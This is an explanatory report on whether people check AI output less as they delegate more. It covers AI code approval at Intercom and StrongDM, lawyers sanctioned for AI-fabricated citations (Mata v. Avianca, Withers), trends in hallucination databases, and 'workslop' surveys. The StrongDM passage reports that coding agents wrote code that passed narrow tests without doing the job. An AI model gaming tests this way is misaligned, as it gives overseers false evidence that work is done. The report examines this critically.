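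At the software company Intercom, AI approves more than 19 per cent of pull requests in the two main codebases without human review, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Separate AI agents check whether a change matches its description, whether its logic is sound and whether it is safe. The system does not approve large changes, which pushes engineers to submit smaller ones. Intercom asked its auditors in advance whether the arrangement met their standards.

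Intercom says its data proves that AI approval has not lowered quality. It reports reverting 0.53 per cent of AI-written changes to its servers' code, compared with 5.39 per cent of human-written ones. But these figures group changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them, and people may have kept the harder work for themselves. A pilot in which none of just over 100 AI-approved changes were reverted is more relevant, but too small to settle much.

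A team at StrongDM, which makes security software, forbids people to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team found that ordinary tests were not enough, because agents would write code that passed a narrow test without doing the job. It now writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, often storing them outside the codebase, and runs the software through them using imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs.

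These scenarios supply the kind of outside standard that *The Specification as Quality Gate* finds missing from most AI review. They also move human checking to an earlier stage, because a scenario that leaves out an important case will not reveal a failure in it. McCarthy gives no error rates, so StrongDM is evidence that a company will work this way, but not that the method works well.

### The case for ending human code review

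*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the general argument for what these companies are doing. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, yet they mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom find deep errors in logic. Now that agents write code faster than people can read it, mandatory human review either delays work or becomes a formality. Monperrus would have a separate agent review the code and call in a person when its confidence is low or the risk is high. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

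The evidence on reviewers' behaviour somewhat supports the claim that human review is weak, though the paper's own citation for rubber-stamping dates from 2015, before coding agents existed. There is less evidence that AI is better at reviewing whole changes. Monperrus relies heavily on benchmarks in which agents fix bugs that have already been reported. Noticing an unreported error in someone else's code is a different skill, and no single review in Song's experiment found half of the planted errors. Monperrus accepts that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and suggests requiring several different models to agree before a change is merged. That would probably help, but the mixed pair in Song's experiment still missed 43 per cent of the errors.

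Opponents also point out that catching errors is only one purpose of review. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,100 public documents in which software developers discuss code review, and mapped the causes and effects they describe. Many developers say that a team comes to understand its code and feel responsible for it by reading it carefully. As one puts it, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". The map includes a loop in which people who review less closely understand the code less well and then become worse at reviewing it. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test. They leave open whether automated review improves or harms code quality and security, because developers disagree.

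Monperrus replies that agents can write an explanation of every change, and that mentoring and pair programming can make up for the lost conversation between colleagues. But reviewers who skip the code may skip the explanation too. Compulsory review doesn't reliably spread understanding either. When Vercel made review optional for low-risk changes, people still reviewed 43 per cent of them, some to share knowledge, but 70 per cent of those reviews contained no comments.

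The two sides disagree less than the title of Monperrus's paper suggests. GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer, says that weighing architecture, mentoring junior developers and deciding whether to build something at all are still human tasks. The software engineer Addy Osmani describes teams that use AI for a first pass but still require a person to sign off. Monperrus would also keep people for major decisions about architecture. The disagreement is over routine changes, where Osmani wants a person to sign off and Monperrus considers that a waste.

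Responsibility for code is harder to hand over to an AI than the job of reading it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules invert how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for this. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it, even if only AI approved it, and must watch how it behaves in use and be ready to undo it. This gives the engineer a reason to read the code, but no rule requires them to. Being accountable for unread code may be a tolerable risk at Intercom, because an engineer can usually reverse a bad change within minutes, but the risk would be much greater where mistakes are hard to undo.

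## How fabricated citations reach the courts

Lawyers already work under the arrangement Intercom adopted for its engineers, in which one named person answers for the work even if an AI system produced it. A judge can fine the lawyer who signed a bad filing, remove them from the case or refer them for discipline, so lawyers have a strong personal reason to read what they sign. Many have still filed papers citing cases that an AI system made up. When judges investigate, they often establish who drafted the document, who signed it and what each person checked, which is more than the log of a merged pull request usually records.

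### What an invented case proves

A legal citation gives the volume and page where a decision appears, and anyone can look it up in a legal database, some of which are free, to check that the decision exists. If a filed brief contains a fabricated citation, either nobody looked it up or somebody did and ignored the result. Few errors in code are such clear evidence of inadequate review, because a reviewer can study a faulty line and still miss the fault.

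Other AI errors take more work to find. If a brief contains an invented quotation from a real case, a search will find the case, but the checker has to open it and look for the words. If the case's holding is misdescribed, only someone who reads the decision will notice. A misdescription is also weaker evidence that nobody checked the brief, because lawyers stretched precedents long before chatbots existed, and careful readers can disagree about what a court held.

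The different kinds of error often occur together. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such filings, lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misdescribed cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs filed a brief, and five days later the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and made-up legal principles.

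One fabricated citation is weak evidence of how carefully a lawyer checked the rest of a filing. If a brief cites 50 cases and one is invented, a lawyer who looks up 40 at random has a one in five chance of missing it. A large number of fabrications is stronger evidence, because if even a quarter of a brief's citations are false, a lawyer who looks up ten at random has about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one. In August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

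### The missed chances in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, handled the case. When it moved to a federal court where Schwartz could not practise, his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record, but Schwartz kept doing the legal work.

According to Judge Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Avianca asked the court in January 2023 to dismiss the suit because Mata had brought it too late. The firm's research service gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, then asked for supporting cases, and its answers included made-up cases. He found two of ChatGPT's cases in the research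 service but could not find another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched for *Varghese* before the first filing or some weeks later.

LoDuca signed that filing on 1 March, under penalty of perjury. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but, by his own account, assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere hard to access. Castel also searched for them, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz assembled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca looked them over and swore to them. Castel observed that the opening passages of *Varghese*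 would have revealed that the case was fake. It starts with a claim over one man's death, then switches to a different man whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case was real. Neither lawyer admitted that the cases were fake until 25 May, after Castel threatened sanctions.

In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, the law required him to find bad faith, not just carelessness. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry, and Schwartz by not disclosing in April that he had failed to find *Varghese*. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different"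 if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's reply or his own orders.

### Lawyers who say they did not know

Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. LoDuca trusted that Schwartz had done the research properly. By April, Schwartz had strong reason to suspect that the cases were fake, and he avoided confirming it. Later court cases involve the same failures: not knowing that AI invents cases, relying on a colleague to check, and knowing the risk but not checking.

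Ignorance of the tool is the cause least relevant to the prediction that people check less as they delegate more. Publicity and training can teach lawyers that a chatbot is not a search engine. But people may still trust a colleague's draft or skip a check they know is necessary, and may do so more often, even when they understand the risk well.

Lawyers were still pleading ignorance in 2026. In September the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal, according to *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. He said he had not understood how much AI could make up. One justice asked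 whether he followed the news, since lawyers' reliance on AI hallucinations was "an above-the-fold story every single day".

Someone had to compare the brief's summary with the trial record to find the invented witnesses, because looking up the citations would not have exposed them. Aarons had used ChatGPT to avoid reading that record. The client is serving a life sentence, and a public defender is now handling his appeal.

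Another plea of ignorance came in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Judge Sharion Aycock found six nonexistent cases cited across three filings, two of them cited on behalf of the plaintiff, Tom Withers, and four on behalf of the city. Her June 2026 order mentions no objection from either side to the other's citations. On each side, a lead lawyer from another state had written the filings with AI, and the filings also carried a Mississippi lawyer's signature.

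Withers's lead lawyer, who practises alone in Louisiana, said she had not known what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her, and cited a 2026 decision by the federal appeals court for the region, which had held that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

These exchanges are poor evidence of how many lawyers did not know that AI could invent cases, because a lawyer who admits knowing the risk comes close to admitting bad faith, and a judge who accepts a claim of ignorance gives the next lawyer an excuse. Lawyers' conduct after a warning is better evidence. Aycock questioned Withers's lead lawyer in January 2026. In March, the lawyer filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and she admitted that she had again not checked them. Whatever she knew when she made her earlier filings, she knew by March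 that AI could invent cases.

### Two signatures and no reader

Federal courts often require an out-of-state lawyer to appear with a local one, who shares responsibility for the case and appears to give each filing a second reader. In *Withers*, nobody had looked up the cited cases, although both lawyers had signed every filing. Measuring review by signatures would have put coverage at 100 per cent.

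The city's local lawyer had previously let his co-counsel add his electronic signature to documents he had not read, and he did not know she was filing the ones in this case. Withers's local lawyer discussed the substance of each draft with the lead lawyer but did not check the citations. After Aycock's first order, the local lawyer had every citation in Withers's filings checked. The check found a false quotation and several misstatements of law that Aycock had not listed.

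Aycock fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case. She found that they had been careless but had not acted in bad faith, and called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". Because she also removed the lead lawyers, both sides had to find new counsel.

Other courts have treated local lawyers differently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (November 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules through a brief with AI-invented authorities, but did not sanction the local lawyer. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but still took responsibility for its errors. In a March 2026 Oregon case, the judge had warned local counsel to take a meaningful part in the case. When they did not, the judge ordered them to pay 15 per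 cent of the other side's costs for the tainted briefing, more than $14,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The judge also permanently dismissed the clients' claims.

The Delaware lawyer's excuse is understandable, but the procedure it describes leaves too little time for review. If a brief citing 40 cases arrives an hour before the deadline, the local lawyer has 90 seconds for each. That may be enough to confirm that a case exists, but it isn't enough to read the decision.

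A Pennsylvania ruling describes the same reliance, this time involving three lawyers. A new lawyer at a New York firm helped prepare a brief with AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), the senior lawyer supervising that work did not read the cases before asking local counsel to sign and file the brief, and he did so without checking the citations. The judge's staff caught the errors. After the senior lawyer fired the new one, the judge criticised the senior lawyer for not using the mistake as a lesson. Mealey's reported in *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) that the brief contained eight fake citations and that the judge imposed a $4,000 sanction.

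In the Florida lawsuit *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, an out-of-state lawyer and a local one both signed a response in April 2025 that cited one invented case. Neither had verified the citation.

Lawyers relied on their colleagues' research long before generative AI, usually with good reason. A colleague who cited a case had normally found it in a database or a book, so even a careless draft seldom cited a decision that did not exist. With AI, a drafter can produce a full set of citations without having seen a single case, so a co-signer who trusts the draft as much as before is relying on a check that may not have taken place. Withers's local lawyer and the city's both said they had not known that their co-counsel were using AI, so they had no particular reason to trust the drafts less.

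Judges depend on their staff in a similar way. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI while preparing rulings the judges later withdrew because of errors. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the rulings had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

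### Lawyers who knew and did not check

The city's lead lawyer in *Withers* could not plausibly claim ignorance. She was a partner in a Texas firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the output of its AI research software, and most of the training courses she had attended in 2025 covered AI. She first told Aycock that the software covered the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, the lawyer said that it did cover Mississippi. Aycock found that she had deliberately disregarded her firm's safeguard. Aycock fined her $3,500 and Withers's lead lawyer $2,500, and barred both from appearing in that court for two years.

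The city's lead lawyer stressed in her defence that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama judge who had called the same defence "a stroke of pure luck" and had warned that accepting it would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers "already confident in their legal conclusion". Such confidence is a plausible reason for not checking. A lawyer who is sure of the law may see the citation as a formality, and a fake case that supports the expected answer gives no cause for suspicion.

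Lawyers do not always change their habits after a warning. The Daily Record (2026) reported that the two managing partners of a small Maryland firm filed briefs with AI-generated false quotations a few months after a threat of sanctions over similar errors in Washington, D.C. They had filed at least five questionable briefs before they promised to stop using the AI tool. They had been using it to revise documents that already contained citations, which can introduce errors after a lawyer has checked the draft, so a careful lawyer would have to check the citations again after every revision.

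Government lawyers have made the same mistake. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that Rudy Renfer, then a federal prosecutor, had drafted a brief with AI and not verified it. The brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated what cases had decided. The court found that he had submitted it knowingly and called this an abuse of the judicial process.

These lawyers knew, or had every reason to know, that they should check the citations, but they did not. This fits the prediction better than ignorance would, but the prediction is that checking declines, and it is hard to tell from such cases whether the lawyers had ever checked more carefully. In *Withers*, the city's lead lawyer worked at a firm that had used its software for only 90 days when Aycock questioned the citations. Withers's lead lawyer had used hers for about six months by the time of the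 hearing. Neither had long to grow complacent through experience, and they may never have started checking. With habituation, a lawyer would instead verify the tool's first 50 citations, find them all genuine, and skip the next 50. Court records seldom go back far enough to show whether this happened.

### Who gets caught, and what they say

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used Charlotin's database to examine 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which lawyers' filings contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. The lawyers worked at 129 firms and public offices:

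| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Half of these lawyers practised alone, so, like developers of one-person software projects, they had no colleague at the firm to read their work. But the table does not show that lawyers in small practices check less. Most American law firms are small, so small firms would make up most of the list even if every firm were equally careful. A fair comparison would use the share of bad filings among all filings from firms of each size, but Pfefferkorn did not have those totals. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing.

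Large firms get caught too. Pfefferkorn's list includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. In December 2025 an Illinois judge ordered a large firm that had represented the Chicago Housing Authority to pay $49,500 to its opponents' lawyers, and one of the firm's own lawyers to pay another $10,000. UIC Law Library reports that the firm's brief misrepresented the law in 14 places. The firm's size did not ensure that someone there checked the brief against the cases it relied on.

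Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56 per cent of Pfefferkorn's cases and defendants' lawyers in 31 per cent; the rest arose in matters such as bankruptcy and family law. Plaintiffs' lawyers may be less careful, or their opponents may more often have the time and money to look up every case. Charlotin's database cannot show which explanation is right, because it includes only filings that a court has addressed.

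Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, and tools from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis appeared in six and three respectively. The Pennsylvania brief's eight fake citations also came from what the ruling called one of the leading legal research tools. Lawyers have relied on such brands for decades to find real cases, and may see less need to check those brands' AI products than a general chatbot.

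Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and one appeared in four within 30 days. Several of a lawyer's filings may already have been before the courts when a judge questioned the first, so repeat cases don't necessarily show defiance. The Louisiana bankruptcy filings are stronger evidence of persistence because the lawyer submitted them after a hearing about the same mistake.

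Many of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's cases had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Drawing on reporting by the technology outlet 404 Media, Pfefferkorn also describes heavy caseloads, health problems, difficulties caring for relatives, and misplaced trust in co-counsel, junior lawyers and support staff. Judges sometimes accept such reasons. The ABA Journal's *Confronted with AI hallucinations in filings, one court shows 'justifiable kindness'* reports that, because a lawyer's husband had recently died, a New York magistrate judge declined to fine her for citing three invented cases.

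The lawyers Pfefferkorn describes had heavy caseloads and were already short of time. They turned to AI for relief, then did not spend enough of the time it saved on looking up the cases. Of the causes of fabricated citations, heavy caseloads come closest to the argument that volume will crowd out checking, but in software the agents create the extra work for reviewers.

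## Whether lawyers' failures to check are becoming more common

Courts have written about far more fabricated citations each year since *Mata v. Avianca*, but the increase does not mean that lawyers have become less careful. If lawyers use AI for twice as many filings and check them as before, courts will see about twice as many fabricated citations. The prediction that people check less as they delegate more is about the share of AI-assisted filings that nobody checked properly, but nearly all the published figures are counts of failures.

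### What Charlotin's database counts

Most of those figures come from the AI Hallucination Cases database. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often AI misled people in court. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

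Charlotin includes a decision if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions in which the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI, which he calls a judgment call. He leaves out accusations that no court endorsed, and he does not try to track the larger number of fake citations that no court wrote about.

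Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer in October 2026, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Some of the others recorded a warning or an order to explain. Some lawyers also appear in several entries, so the number of entries doesn't equal the number of careless lawyers.

### A steep rise that may have ended

Charlotin's database held 116 cases on 25 May 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by late December, about 90 per cent of them decided that year. The total reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026, 2,184 on 10 October and 2,334 by 23 November. Charlotin added about five entries a day from late December to early October, and three to four a day after that.

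A running total can only grow, so the dates of the decisions show the trend better. Robert reports 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to 23 November. In early April, Charlotin said the rate was still increasing, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By November he attributed a decline largely to better AI models and tools.

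Late entries probably explain some of this decline. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held only 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions afterwards, an increase of a third. A smaller increase, 23 per cent, would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the first. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, gives figures which imply that the database already held 939 of the 944 older decisions in October. Late entries therefore seem to arrive within months, and the count for early 2026 is probably close to complete. The evidence supports a levelling off during 2026 fairly well, but the size of any fall is not yet clear.

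A separate Canadian count also rose steeply and then more slowly. Law360 Canada reports that researchers who searched published decisions for fictitious citations found seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, a pace of about 125 a year, roughly one and a half times the 2025 total. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 cases by late October 2026, though it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

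### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Most of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. Vaquill's US count in October 2026 had 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, a split of about 60 to 40. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported the same split four months earlier.

People without a lawyer have no professional duty to a client and often no subscription to a legal database, so their mistakes are weak evidence of whether lawyers are checking less. The share of federal civil cases they brought also rose to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, after two decades at about 11 per cent, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Their 41,490 filings that year were nearly double the average before AI. A growing total of mistakes could therefore come partly from more people suing without a lawyer.

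Cases involving lawyers rose almost as fast as those involving people representing themselves. When Pfefferkorn downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025, there were 117 for lawyers and 160 for people representing themselves. A year later, the number of entries had grown fivefold for lawyers and five and a half times for people representing themselves.

### From a number to a rate

Vaquill counted four US entries involving a lawyer that were decided in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 466. Annual growth would then have slowed from roughly fifteenfold in 2025 to just over twofold in 2026. If lawyers also doubled the number of filings they prepared with AI in 2026, known failures per AI-assisted filing would have risen by only about an eighth, which is too little to distinguish from errors in the count.

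The comparison is less reassuring if both years are counted up to the same date. Pfefferkorn's 117 entries included those from 2023 and 2024. Subtracting the 18 that Vaquill assigns to those years leaves about 99 for 2025 up to early October, and 361 is about 3.6 times as many. The rest of the 207 either came from the last twelve weeks of 2025 or were added to the database late. The same-date comparison may overstate the increase, because the database was only six months old in October 2025 and Charlotin may have been missing more decisions then. The full-year figure of 466 could also be too high if decisions keep falling, as they seem to have done worldwide.

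The conclusion depends on how much lawyers' use of AI grew:

| Growth in AI-assisted filings, 2025 to 2026 | Change in failure rate if known failures grew 2.25 times | Change in failure rate if they grew 3.6 times |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth more | Up 88% | Up 200% |
| Twice as many | Up 13% | Up 80% |
| Three times as many | Down 25% | Up 20% |
| Four times as many | Down 44% | Down 10% |

Surveys do not show which row is right. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Summer associates are law students on temporary jobs and do not sign court filings. The share of people who use AI also misses most of the relevant growth, which is in how much each person uses it. A lawyer who used AI for one memo in 2025 and for every brief in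 2026 counts as one user in both years, and once nearly everyone uses AI, the share can hardly rise.

Researchers can instead look for AI-written text in the filings themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. They calibrated existing detectors on a test set of filings from Charlotin's database, where invented cases reveal AI use. Their estimate is the share of complaints that resemble those filings more closely than they resemble pre-ChatGPT ones.

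Estimates of how many court filings are AI-written are nearly useless unless the detector is carefully calibrated. One detector labelled anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same 2026 complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* had already criticised a study of court filings for relying on Pangram, a commercial detector whose accuracy test did not include legal text. Complaints are also an awkward place to look for unchecked work, since they mainly set out facts and usually cite fewer cases than briefs do.

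Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* instead compares known US cases with all litigation. It counts more than 955 cases against roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, cautions that the real number of bad filings is almost certainly higher. The lawsuit total is also much too large for judging lawyers' care, because it includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI and many that ended before anyone filed a brief. Nor does a low rate show that failures aren't becoming more common.

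### Whether AI tools invent fewer cases

A lawyer who never checks will file fewer fabricated citations if the AI system produces fewer. Charlotin thinks this explains most of the recent decline, but the best controlled test is evidence against this for the free version of ChatGPT. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been ChatGPT's free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 resulting citations and counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference.

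About 25 per cent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to look up. The test doesn't cover any models released in 2026, so Charlotin could still be right about the tools that lawyers use now.

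Products made for lawyers search a legal database before answering, which should prevent many fabrications. In *Hallucination-Free*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) still found errors in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from the commercial research tools they tested. Westlaw's tool had nearly twice the error rate of the other legal tools and was accurate 42 per cent of the time. These rates are not comparable with the ChatGPT figures, because the study counted as errors both false statements and false claims that a source supported a statement. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* warns that the study appears to have tested older versions of the products and should be read with caution in 2026. The same post discusses a federal appeal in which a lawyer got errors from a newer Westlaw tool, apparently after August 2025. The lawyer's briefs contained invented quotations and misstated rulings,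 though every case they cited was real.

Better tools can hide a decline in checking. The number of court decisions depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how many of the drafts contain a fabrication, how often the lawyer misses it, and how often a court then notices and writes about it. With invented figures, two different versions of 2026 give the same count:

| | 2025 | 2026, lawyers equally careful | 2026, lawyers less careful but tools better |
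|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Drafts containing a fabricated citation | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Of those, filed uncorrected | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Of those, leading to a court decision | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| Court decisions | 200 | 450 | 450 |

In the last column, lawyers are twice as likely to let a fabrication through as in the middle column, yet no more fabrications reach the courts. A falling count would also be ambiguous, since it could mean either that lawyers had learned to check or that they had stopped checking but the tools had improved more than enough to offset this.

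### Who is looking for fake citations

The share of failures that courts notice has probably risen, because opponents now have more reason to look. Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers have realised they can ask to be paid for the time they spend contesting a filing with fake citations. Courts have also begun to expect such checks. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court encouraged the parties to be more diligent in flagging citation errors. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, recent rulings suggest that every party must check every other party's citations. With opponents checking more, courts would notice more failures even if lawyers were not making more of them.

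Decisions have become easier to find. Westlaw and Lexis add a notice to decisions that discuss material suspected to be fabricated by AI. According to UNC Law Library, the notice appeared on 797 decisions in Westlaw and 889 in Lexis by early June 2026, when Charlotin's database listed 1,058 for the United States. Searches for these notices can still fail. The law librarian who made the comparison had set up an alert for Westlaw's notice, but the alert stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording.

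Each year's count partly reflects earlier behaviour, because courts can take months to rule on a lawyer's failure to check. In one Oregon appeal, the opposing side pointed out the fabricated citations in April 2025, the judges questioned the lawyer about them that November, and the court ruled in March 2026, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*. The case counts towards 2026, although the lawyer failed to check the brief in or before April 2025. Some of the growth in early 2026 may therefore come from carelessness a year earlier, and any changes lawyers made during 2026 may not affect the count until 2027.

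Other failures are never counted, and the errors may be getting harder to notice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. A simple search won't expose these errors, so if AI systems are now misquoting real cases instead of inventing them, the number of known failures could fall while the number of bad filings stayed the same.

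### What an audit of court filings would need

An audit of filings drawn at random from each year would avoid most of these biases. Researchers would look up every citation, so the share of filings found to contain a nonexistent case would not depend on how hard opponents looked or how long judges took to rule. To measure how carefully lawyers check, researchers would still need to estimate how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI and how often the tools invented cases.

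Liu and colleagues, who are sometimes cited for the growth in bad filings, compiled more than 1,000 filings from their own research and public collections, including Charlotin's. Their total did not come from an audit, and it shares the biases of those collections. Their main contribution is a test of whether AI systems can look up citations. They took excerpts from appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, altered some of the citations, added a set of AI-written case summaries, and asked several models to find the errors.

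OpenAI's GPT-5, equipped with search tools, found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8 per cent), but 76.1 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Fabricated cases were easier to catch. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, reports that GPT-5 caught every nonexistent citation.

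False alarms would be a serious problem in an audit because fabrications are rare. If one filing in a thousand contained a fabricated case, researchers would need roughly 20,000 filings from each of two years to tell whether the rate had doubled. With 20 citations per filing, that is 400,000 citations a year. A checker that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce about 4,000 false alarms, while only about 20 filings would contain a real fabrication.

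Many of those false alarms would come from gaps in free legal databases. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a large free collection of court opinions, did not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about two-thirds. A reliable audit would need access to Westlaw or Lexis, and people to check what the software flagged.

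Audits of court documents have begun. In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, Ash (2026) begins by asking what a careful audit of a thousand recent documents would find. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat the audit on filings from several years, including some from before ChatGPT, since lawyers made citation errors then too. In the old briefs that Liu and colleagues used, the AI checker found more than ten citation mistakes that their authors had missed.

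## Unchecked AI output passed to coworkers

An opposing lawyer who looks up a fake citation is doing a check that the lawyer who signed the filing skipped. Similarly, when an office worker forwards an AI-written report without reading it properly, a colleague has to work out what is wrong with it. In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab named such output "workslop". Workslop complicates the prediction that people will check AI's work less, because some of the checking may only have moved from the sender to the recipient.

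### What makes something workslop

MacLellan (2025), in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity*, gives the researchers' definition as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance the task. Both conditions must hold, so the definition excludes an AI-drafted report that helps the reader after the sender has corrected it, and a rough AI draft that the sender labels as one.

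Fahn and Li, writing for the University of Hong Kong, argue that weak work was easier to spot before chatbots, because length, polish and coherence were rough signs of effort. Someone who knew nothing about a market would have struggled to write ten pages on it. With AI, the same person can send ten fluent pages within minutes, and the reader may be halfway through before realising that they have no substance.

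Workslop is defined by the quality of the work, whether or not the sender checked it. Counts of workslop can therefore include bad work that the sender read in full but didn't know the subject well enough to correct. They miss unchecked work that turned out fine and bad work whose faults the recipient never noticed.

### The BetterUp and Stanford survey

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers from August and September 2025. Forty per cent had received workslop in the past month, and 53 per cent admitted sending it at least some of the time. Recipients spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each incident.

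The number of respondents varies between accounts, though the main percentages hardly change. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives 1,004 in its text and 1,150 in a footnote to its infographic, without explaining the difference. It puts the time lost at 1 hour 51 minutes. The researchers' own paper, *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has 962 respondents, of whom 38 per cent had received workslop and 52.7 per cent had sent some. If these are all the same survey, the most likely explanation is that the researchers excluded more incomplete or careless answers from some analyses than from others.

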